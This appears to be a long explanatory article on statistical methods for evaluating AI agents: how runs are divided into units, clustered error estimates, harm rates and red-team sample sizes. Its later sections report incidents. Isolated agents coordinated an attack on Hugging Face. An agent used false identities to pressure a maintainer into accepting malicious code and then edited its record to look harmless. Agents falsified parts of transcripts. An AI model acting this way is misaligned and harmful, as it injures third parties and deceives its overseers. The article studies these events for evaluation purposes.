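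In the most direct test, dividing the run into states helped only slightly. On SWE-agent, features for each state scored 0.790 in repeated tests, while features of the whole sequence, such as its length and how often each event occurred, scored 0.771. Both scores varied by more than 0.02 between tests, which is more than the difference between them. The features for each state also included message lengths and errors, which could account for the whole difference because the other set lacked them.

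Cho and colleagues compared fixed and empirical units more directly by repeating the test with states found by Alergia, the algorithm behind ATLAS. Alergia separates events with the same label if different events tend to follow them. Both tests used the same kinds of features and the same classifier.

| Collection | States set by the latest label | States found by Alergia |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom customer service | 0.923 | 0.748 |
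| Airline customer service | 0.792 | 0.664 |
| Retail customer service | 0.713 | 0.576 |
| SWE-agent | 0.790 | 0.709 |
| WebArena (web browsing) | 0.864 | 0.844 |
| AgentNet (computer use) | 0.871 | 0.871 |

The simpler states did better in eight of the nine collections tested and tied in the ninth. Cho and colleagues attribute this to Alergia spreading the same runs over more states, which leaves fewer examples in each. The result is evidence against assuming that states with a better theoretical justification will predict better. But the comparison covers only one setting of one algorithm, and a stricter rule for splitting states might have narrowed the gap.

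In the customer-service collections, the same task could also appear in both the training and held-out runs, because four models attempted the same tasks and Cho and colleagues divided the runs at random. A classifier could therefore do well partly by recognising tasks that agents often fail. Keeping all runs of a task in the same set would prevent this.

Cho and colleagues also simulated a monitor that stops a run when it seems to be repeating itself. On SWE-agent, it stopped runs after 32% of their length on average, and 85.9% of the runs it stopped were failures. But 84.3% of all the runs failed, so stopping runs at random would have been almost as accurate. On the retail runs, only 31.0% of the runs it stopped were failures, slightly worse than chance.

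The machines transferred well between models but not between tasks. A machine built from one model's customer-service runs followed 96% to 99% of another model's events on average. Failure prediction dropped more, from an average AUROC of 0.877 on the same model to 0.786 on a different one, and the worst pair of models scored 0.54. All the models had the same tools, so their runs had the same labels. When Cho and colleagues replayed runs from one collection through another's machine, it followed at most 51% of events.

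### Stages against whole runs

Unlike *Automata from Agent Traces*, *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that an agent receives under different units. It scores the same runs as wholes and in stages. Before a run begins, a language model drafts several plans from the task and the list of tools, and a program keeps the milestones that appear in most of the valid plans. A stage ends when the agent reaches a milestone. The evidence for that stage goes back to the latest earlier milestone that every route must pass through.

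In the kettle refund, a stage might run from finding the order to paying the £38, including the rejected request for £42. DynSTEER combines both approaches because it sets the milestones in advance, much like subgoals, but the agent's behaviour determines where each stage's boundaries fall.

Shi and colleagues tested four models on 509 tasks from ToolSandbox, a test of tool use, and on 39 coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro. They measured how clearly each scoring method separated the models:

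D = (σ/μ) √q.

Here μ is the mean of the four models' scores, σ is their standard deviation, and q is the share of pairs of models whose scores differ by more than one point out of 100. On ToolSandbox, D was 0.0270 for whole runs and 0.0500 for stages. On SWE-bench Pro, it was 0.0324 for whole runs and 0.0857 for stages.

Besides changing the unit, DynSTEER gives more weight to aspects of the work where the agent did badly, sends doubtful cases to a stronger judge and stops runs that look hopeless. Shi and colleagues removed these features in turn on 100 of the ToolSandbox tasks.

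| Scoring method | D |
|---|---|
| Whole run | 0.0228 |
| DynSTEER | 0.0528 |
| Without changing weights | 0.0414 |
| Without changing judges | 0.0439 |
| Without changing weights or judges | 0.0311 |
| Without stopping early | 0.0286 |

Removing only early stopping eliminated about four-fifths of the gain. Shi and colleagues argue that the stages must help, because every version still separated the models better than whole-run scoring did. But no version removed early stopping and the changing weights and judges together, so the results don't show how much the stages contribute. Whole-run scoring on ToolSandbox also used the benchmark's own program, while DynSTEER used its own judges, so even a version with only the stages would have differed from whole-run scoring in more than the unit.

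An evaluator could increase D without making the scores more accurate, for example by adding ten points to the best model's score. On SWE-bench Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro came last of the four models when Shi and colleagues scored whole runs and second when they scored stages. An evaluator would need a separate standard, such as expert reviews of the same runs, to tell which ranking is more accurate.

The milestones were imperfect too. In a comparison with milestones that experts wrote for ToolSandbox, 84% of the tool operations in the generated plans were correct, and the plans included 82% of the operations the experts had listed. Scoring stages takes far fewer judge calls than scoring every step. DynSTEER called its judge models 7 to 21 times per 100 agent steps, depending on the model and the benchmark.

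### Cuts where a model is unsure

The clearest comparison of learned and fixed cuts comes from research on training models to reason. A process reward model scores partial solutions to a problem, so its developers must decide where each part ends, and many use line breaks. *AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead cut where the solution-writing model's confidence in its next token (a word or part of a word) was lowest, with the threshold set so that about 2% of tokens marked a boundary. These cuts often fell inside a calculation, whereas confidence was usually very high at line breaks.

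Liu, Lu and colleagues then used reward models to guide two other models, based on Mistral and Llama, through school and competition mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. Math-Shepherd and ER-PRM are earlier reward models included for comparison, and the last two columns are versions of the team's own reward model.

| Problems and solver | No guidance | Math-Shepherd | ER-PRM | AdaptiveStep, Llama version | AdaptiveStep, Mistral version |
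|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School, Mistral | 77.1 | 75.7 | 75.1 | 79.5 | 77.3 |
| School, Llama | 81.8 | 81.7 | 81.6 | 83.5 | 82.6 |
| Competition, Mistral | 25.0 | 27.6 | 27.8 | 28.6 | 26.8 |
| Competition, Llama | 38.8 | 41.0 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 41.2 |

The Llama version of AdaptiveStep scored highest in every row, beating the better of the two earlier models by 0.8 to 3.9 points. The Mistral version scored below both of them in one row. The table does not isolate the effect of the cuts, because the reward models also differed in their training data. The guidance method may also have favoured AdaptiveStep, because it used the reward model wherever the solver had low confidence in its next token, which is the kind of place where AdaptiveStep was trained to give scores.

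*Believe Your Model* (2026) compares cutting a model's reasoning at paragraph breaks with cutting it at tokens where the model is very uncertain. Cutting wherever uncertainty was high made the steps far too short, so the researchers had to add a minimum length. They preferred paragraph breaks because these kept each piece of reasoning whole. Segment Policy Optimization, a 2025 training method, also uses low-probability tokens to decide where to divide a model's answer, so that training can reward or penalise each segment separately.

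All this work concerns training models or guiding their reasoning, so it is only indirect evidence about evaluating agents. A way of dividing text that helps a model learn arithmetic may give poor units for counting an agent's mistakes. The divisions also depend on the model's own probabilities, so an evaluator could divide the same text in different places if two different models wrote it. Companies often don't publish those probabilities, and without them an outside evaluator could not divide the text this way.

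### The case for fixed units

The best argument for fixed units is that an evaluator can commit to them before seeing results. For example, a shop could announce that it will report the share of turns in which its agent says something false about refunds. Another team could apply the same definition to a different agent, and neither could improve its score by changing where units begin and end.

Units that a program learns separately from each model lack this advantage. Suppose an old agent's stages average six steps and 5% of them contain an error, while a new agent's stages average 12 steps and 9% contain an error. The new agent's error rate per stage is almost twice as high. But if no stage contains more than one error, the new agent makes slightly fewer errors per step, with 0.75 per 100 steps compared with the old agent's 0.83.

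Fixed units can still be badly chosen. In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, the CodeArts Model Team (2026) warns that cutting a trajectory into equal lengths can separate an action from its result and distort a judge's view of both pieces. Its system for selecting training data looks for safer places to cut and carries a summary of each piece into the next. Evaluators can avoid the worst of this problem by measuring windows in complete steps, which keeps each tool call with its result.

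An evaluator who uses only fixed units can still pick a flattering one, for example by calculating error rates per step, per turn and per episode and then publishing the lowest. Announcing the choice of unit in advance prevents this, and an evaluator can do that with a learned unit too, once the rule for finding it is final.

### Can units chosen for order be evidence of order?

One objection to Skinner's test is that it selects units that make behaviour look orderly, so finding order in them is unsurprising. If an evaluator tries many ways of dividing a log, keeps the one with the lowest entropy and reports that the agent is predictable, the apparent predictability comes partly from choosing that division.

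The online article for *Automata from Agent Traces* presents it as significant that three methods arrived at nearly the same number of states. According to the full paper, Cho and colleagues set the number for one of them, a hidden Markov model, to match their own machine's, so those two were certain to agree. Alergia, another of the three, chose its own number, but for the web-browsing runs in WebArena it found 149 states where their machine had 25.

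The answer to the objection is to separate the search for a unit from the test of it:

1. Divide the tasks into two sets, keeping all the runs of each task together. If the claim is about new models, keep the runs of at least one model out of the first set as well.
2. Search the first set for units as freely as you like.
3. Freeze the rule, including any labels, thresholds, prompts and the version of any language model that applies them.
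4. Write down what the units should predict, how to score the predictions and which fixed unit to compare them with.
5. Apply both rules to the second set once, and report the result even if the fixed unit wins.

Freezing the division makes false discoveries much less likely. In the earlier example of an agent that tossed a coin after each of ten failures, an evaluator who tried 100 divisions had about a 20% chance of finding one that fitted perfectly. If the evaluator then froze that division and its prediction for each group, the chance that it would fit ten new tosses perfectly would be 1 in 1,024.

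A learned unit, once frozen, also has to beat the fixed one by more than chance would explain. Suppose each unit is used to predict the same 200 new choices from separate tasks, and the learned unit gets 10 more right. If exactly one of the two predictions is right in 30 cases, the learned unit was right in 20 of them and the fixed unit in 10. If the units were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about 10% of the time, so this lead is weak evidence that the learned unit predicts better.

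A unit that passes the test captures something that recurs in new runs, but several different units could pass, so its boundaries may not be the only correct ones. The order might come from the harness, as with the alternating actions and replies in SWE-agent, so the evaluator should check whether the unit predicts the agent's own choices.

A frozen rule also makes learned units comparable over time, because an evaluator can apply last year's rule to this year's agent. If the new agent does things the old rule can't classify, the share of unclassified steps will rise, and the evaluator may need a new rule. Running both rules on the old logs would then show how much of any change in the score comes from the rule.

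Cho and colleagues come closest to this procedure, because they built machines from one model's runs and tested them on another's. But their states came from hand-written labels, and they did not compare those states with turns or ten-step windows. Shi and colleagues compared stages with whole runs but changed the judging at the same time. None of these studies divides the same agent runs by both a fixed rule and a learned one, keeps the judge the same, and tests both on new tasks. Until a study does, it remains a reasonable hypothesis that empirical units improve agent evaluations, and an evaluator who wants to publish a score has more reason to use a fixed unit.

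## How many independent observations does an evaluation contain, and what does a rate of harm mean?

Once an evaluator has chosen a unit and counted the units, readers need to know the score's margin of error, which depends on how many of those units are independent.

Turns within an episode are not independent, because one early misreading can affect every later turn. Episodes on the same task are not independent either. If the task's refund policy is ambiguous about cracked kettles, the agent meets the same ambiguity in every episode. Statisticians call a group of related observations a cluster.

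### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, r, measures how alike the observations in a cluster are. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), which applies it to agents, defines it as the share of the total variance that is between tasks. If r is 0, knowing which task the agent attempted does not help to predict whether a run succeeded. If r is 1, all runs of a task end the same way.

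If every cluster contains m observations, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent observations by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)r.

The formula comes from survey research, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits it to Kish (1965). When clusters differ in size, it is reasonable to use the average size as m.

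Suppose an evaluator runs 100 tasks five times each and r is 0.6. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6, or 3.4, so the 500 episodes carry about as much information as 147 independent ones. If the agent succeeds half the time, accounting for the clustering raises the standard error from 2.2 to 4.1 percentage points and widens the 95% confidence interval from about 46–54% to about 42–58%.

The same formula shows how to spend a testing budget:

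| Design | Episodes | Equivalent independent episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 100 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 tasks, 5 runs each | 500 | 147 | 4.1 points |
| 100 tasks, 20 runs each | 2,000 | 161 | 3.9 points |
| 500 tasks, 1 run each | 500 | 500 | 2.2 points |

However many times the evaluator repeats the 100 tasks, the results can't provide more information about the agent's average than 100/0.6, or about 167, independent episodes would. Repeats are still the only way to measure consistency, but a very consistent agent has a high r, so each repeat adds less information about its average.

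The correlation has to be estimated from data because it varies widely. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of agents that write to their own store of information, 360 runs covered 36 facts from Wikidata, with ten runs per fact. The correlation between runs on the same fact was only 0.077 and the design effect was 1.69, so the runs were equivalent to about 213 independent runs. Even this mild clustering could change a conclusion. When the runs were counted as independent, one result was barely significant, with a z-score of 1.99 against the usual threshold of 1.96. Applying the design effect would lower the z-score to about 1.5. The paper uses the design effect as a rule of thumb and relies on a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole facts, keeping all the runs for each.

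Small units from the same source can be very similar. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) analyses 25,028 partial solutions from only 500 questions, about 50 per question. The design effect was 30.8, so the collection is worth about 812 independent records, although a second method gave about 1,300. The partial solutions are pieces of a model's reasoning rather than an agent's actions, but scoring every step of every episode produces data with the same structure.

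### Clustered errors for model evaluations

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought clustered standard errors from the social sciences into the evaluation of language models. He treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, imaginary population. If s̄ is the average score, n the number of questions and sᵢ,c the score on question i in cluster c, then

SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ,c − s̄)(sⱼ,c − s̄),

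where the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. A pair adds to the error if both scores are above average or both are below. The evaluator does not need to assume a value for r, because the scores themselves supply the correlation.

Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones would. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. RACE-H has about three questions per passage and DROP has about 16, which probably explains much of the difference.

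For agents, the obvious cluster is the task, unless several tasks use the same website or codebase. A fault in how the agent handles that website or codebase will affect all of those tasks, so the website or codebase is the better cluster.

Clustering adds less uncertainty to a comparison of two agents when both attempt the same tasks, because some tasks are hard for both. Miller recommends subtracting one agent's score from the other's on each task and calculating the standard error of the average difference. In the example of 100 tasks run five times, treating the two averages as if they came from separate tests would give a standard error of 5.8 points for the difference between them. If the agents' underlying success rates have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, the paired method reduces the standard error to 4.4 points.

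He also warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At a temperature of zero, it gets each question either always right or always wrong. Repeated answers then agree, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions can't reduce that variance.

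### These tasks, or tasks like them?

Whether an evaluator should include the variation between tasks depends on the claim. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate a claim about a fixed benchmark from a claim about the wider population of tasks it represents. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the average for the wider population is

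(τ² + σ²/N) / M,

where τ² is the variance of the agent's true success rates across tasks and σ² is the average variance of a single run within a task. More runs shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both. For a claim about the fixed benchmark alone, τ² drops out.

The correct standard error for the 500 episodes above therefore depends on which average is being estimated. It is 1.4 points for the agent's average on those 100 tasks and 4.1 points for its average on tasks like them. The ordinary calculation gives 2.2 points, which is wrong for both.

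Milletarì and Kundu of Microsoft illustrate the mistake with simulated data for 20 tasks run 20 times each. Treating all 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, while accounting for which task each run came from gave 7.3. As they increased the simulation to 100 runs per task, the first standard error kept shrinking, but the second still reflected the uncertainty of having only 20 tasks.

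The formula assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the population of interest. This is often doubtful because benchmark designers usually choose tasks deliberately. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

Hierarchical models can handle several levels of clustering at once. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) fitted one to tests of agents on fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. The model grouped tasks by benchmark and used partial pooling, which pulls an estimate based on little data towards the average of the others. In this analysis, a higher temperature significantly lowered one AI model's success rate but not another's. Adding a level that grouped benchmarks by domain made the fit slightly worse, so extra levels do not always help.

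### Episodes that were not separate

All these calculations assume that the evaluator knows which observations belong together. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, each meant to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of those agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

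An evaluator who counted each agent as a separate episode would record 700 attacks, but most of these agents joined something already under way. METR sampled 30 trajectories at random and found that in nine of them the agent had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. The whole event is close to one observation for estimating how often such an attack begins. It provides 1,200 observations for estimating how often an agent in contact with the others joins in, and about 58% did, but these observations are heavily clustered. METR doesn't report the correlation between agents. If it were only 0.05, the design effect for a cluster of 1,200 would be about 61, and the agents would provide about as much information as 20 independent ones.

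The contact also affects ordinary scores. If an agent solves a task with another agent's help, its success doesn't measure what it can do alone. Removing the agents known to have communicated would not fully fix the data. METR found that the agents that looked for a way to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks, so the remaining sample would contain too few agents with such tasks. The evaluator would need to rerun the tasks with working isolation. Studying how groups of agents behave would require many separate groups, since one group can't show how groups differ.

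### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered a smaller version of this problem in the same month. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. That is 0.16 actions per run, and 8.2% of runs contained at least one. As with the forty bad turns, the two figures differ because the actions clustered in a few runs.

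AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine affected runs were of Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Actions per run | Affected runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 0.40 | 9 (20.9%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 0.06 | 1 (2.9%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 19 | 0.16 | 10 (8.2%) |

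The overall 8.2% does not describe any of the models, and it would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often. The zeros do not establish that the other five are safe, because those models had only about nine runs each on average, and nine clean, independent runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 28% at 95% confidence.

The uncertainty around the 8.2% rate is larger than the 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%, which assumes that all 122 runs were independent. AISI reports that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. That agent left accounts and other material online, which later agents found and used. Some of the later runs might not have been affected if the first had never happened.

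The rates also come from one unusual setup. AISI had allowed open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. AISI therefore declines to estimate how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that turning a count of failures into a rate requires a record of exposure, such as the hours worked or the number of tool calls. AISI's post gives the number of runs but not the total number of actions the agents took. The 0.16 is therefore the number of unsanctioned actions per run, and readers cannot calculate from it what share of all actions were unsanctioned.

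### From a rate per action to the risk of a deployment

Suppose an evaluator knows that each action has a probability p of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n actions causes harm is then 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in 100,000, an agent that takes 100,000 actions has a 63% chance of causing harm at least once, and a busy service could reach that number in a day. The expected number of harmful actions is one, but 37% of such deployments would have none and some would have two or more.

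Clustering changes how harmful actions are distributed, but not their expected number. The table compares three agents that all cause harm in one action per 100,000 on average. The second has episodes of 100 actions, and every episode with any harm contains exactly ten harmful actions. The third is harmless at 99 companies in 100, but at the other one a settings fault makes one action in 1,000 harmful.

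| How harmful actions occur | Chance of any harm in 100,000 actions | Average number if there is any |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | 1.6 |
| Ten at a time in one episode | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| In one company out of 100 | 1% | 100 |

A company choosing between these agents would want to know which row applies to it. If one harmful action causes a disaster and nine more make it no worse, the second agent is much safer than the first. If the damage grows with every action, the two are equally harmful on average, but the second agent causes rarer, larger incidents. A regulator responsible for a thousand companies would expect about 1,000 harmful actions from any of the three agents.

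### What a clean test proves

The same arithmetic limits what an evaluator can conclude from a test that found no harm. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works through these limits for red-team tests, in which evaluators try to provoke harmful behaviour. If 520 independent prompts produce no harm, the harm rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. If the true rate is one in 100,000, a test of 100,000 trials has a 36.8% chance of finding no harm, and reducing that chance to 5% takes almost 300,000 trials.

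Clean results are still strong evidence about common harms. Kaur compares two hypotheses, one with half the harm rate of the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 clean prompts multiply the odds in favour of the safer hypothesis by about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies the odds by only 1.3.

Clustering makes a test with no harmful responses less reassuring, because one harmless response makes others in the same cluster more likely. A model with a harm rate of 1% would give no harmful responses to 520 independent prompts only 0.5% of the time. If the prompts are instead 52 families of ten paraphrases, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, that chance rises to about 2.6% under the beta-binomial model that Kaur recommends for such data. She advises against putting the effective sample size into the usual formula, because the design effect corrects the variance,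 not the probability of seeing zero harmful responses.

An evaluator also has to state what one trial is. Kaur gives the example of an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, adapting each to the previous reply. That campaign is one trial, and a second trial requires a fresh start with a different operator or random seed. Counting each probe as a trial would inflate the sample size a hundredfold.

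A rate of harm per prompt can obscure the rate per response. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts led Claude 2 to produce a response worse than a standard refusal, a rate of 1.2%. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but did not report how many of those were harmful. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. That rate matters more for deployment because users receive individual responses.

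Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, had to assume the harm rates in her calculations, but her conclusions about sample size do not depend on which rates are realistic. She acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old.

### Forecasting harm that no test has seen

An evaluator can learn more from each prompt by measuring its probability of causing harm, even when the first response is harmless. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability. One prompt might lead a model to give dangerous instructions once in 50 responses and another once in a billion. If prompt i has probability pᵢ and the model answers each of n prompts once, the chance of at least one harmful response is

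1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Most of the risk often comes from a few prompts with unusually high probabilities of harm, and a small test will probably miss the worst prompts in a large deployment. Jones and colleagues therefore drop the assumption that every prompt is equally risky and forecast the highest probabilities from the trend in the test. They convert each prompt's probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maximums, suggests that under fairly general conditions the score exceeded by only one prompt in n rises linearly with log n, so they fit a line to the ten highest test scores and extend it to larger n.

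They tried the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50, because some misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

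Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, so the results do not cover users who change their requests or attackers who adapt. They tested single replies and multiple-choice questions, and the largest deployment they simulated was at most a thousand times the size of the test. For most of the experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful text directly from the model. An agent can cause the same harm through many different sequences of actions, so an evaluator would have to estimate the probability by running each task many times. That would take a lot of computation for long tasks, though evaluators could reduce this by stopping early on tasks that look safe, as Jones and colleagues suggest for prompts.

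### One severe action among thousands

A rate of harm counts every harmful action equally. Suppose a judge scores each turn for harm from 0 to 10, and two agents each complete 2,000 turns. One agent makes ten trivial mistakes that score 1 each. The other deletes a customer's only copy of some records, which scores 10, and does nothing else wrong. Both average 0.005. If the second agent took twice as many harmless turns, its average would roughly halve, but the records would still be gone.

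An evaluator can avoid this by reporting the worst action in each episode and counting severe actions separately. Pan and colleagues also call for benchmarks to report severity and the extremes of the distribution as well as averages. Even an average of whole-task results can hide losses on individual tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on 104 simulated banking-support tasks. Its average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but the observed rate fell on 28 of the tasks. Some of those falls were chance, but a bank that relied on one of those tasks would want to check before switching.

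Scoring actions one at a time can miss severe harm if no single action looks severe. In AISI's most serious case, an agent researched the maintainers of an open-source project, created false identities and used them to press a maintainer into accepting malicious code. When someone later challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Reading about maintainers is ordinary behaviour, and opening an account often is too, so a reviewer needs the whole transcript to see what these steps were for.

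Transcripts also show why agents fail. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* examined 6,390 attempts by agents based on nine models at 71 cybersecurity tasks, with ten attempts per model on each task. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's misuse detector in 30%. Several often gave up on difficult tasks, and in about 30% of their messages they said in some form that the task was unsolvable. A pass rate counts all of these as failures, along with any caused by bugs in the test. Suppose an agent passes 45% of its attempts and refuses another 10%. It passed half of the attempts it didn't refuse, which is the more useful figure for someone worried about what it could do if its refusals stopped working.

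Most evaluators don't have time to read thousands of transcripts, so they usually rely on language models as judges to find suspicious passages. When harms are rare, even an accurate judge produces mostly false alarms. Suppose ten of 10,000 episodes contain a harmful action, and the judge catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag nine harmful episodes and about 100 harmless ones. People can read about 109 transcripts, and AISI combined automated scanning with expert reading in this way after its incident. But a company that published the raw share of flagged episodes would overstate the rate of harm about elevenfold.

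Transcripts may be unreliable, and so may the reading of them. METR had about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. It also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Evaluators can guard against falsification by comparing a transcript with records the agent cannot change, such as network logs kept on another machine. AISI discovered its incident through unusual network traffic, before anyone had read the transcripts.
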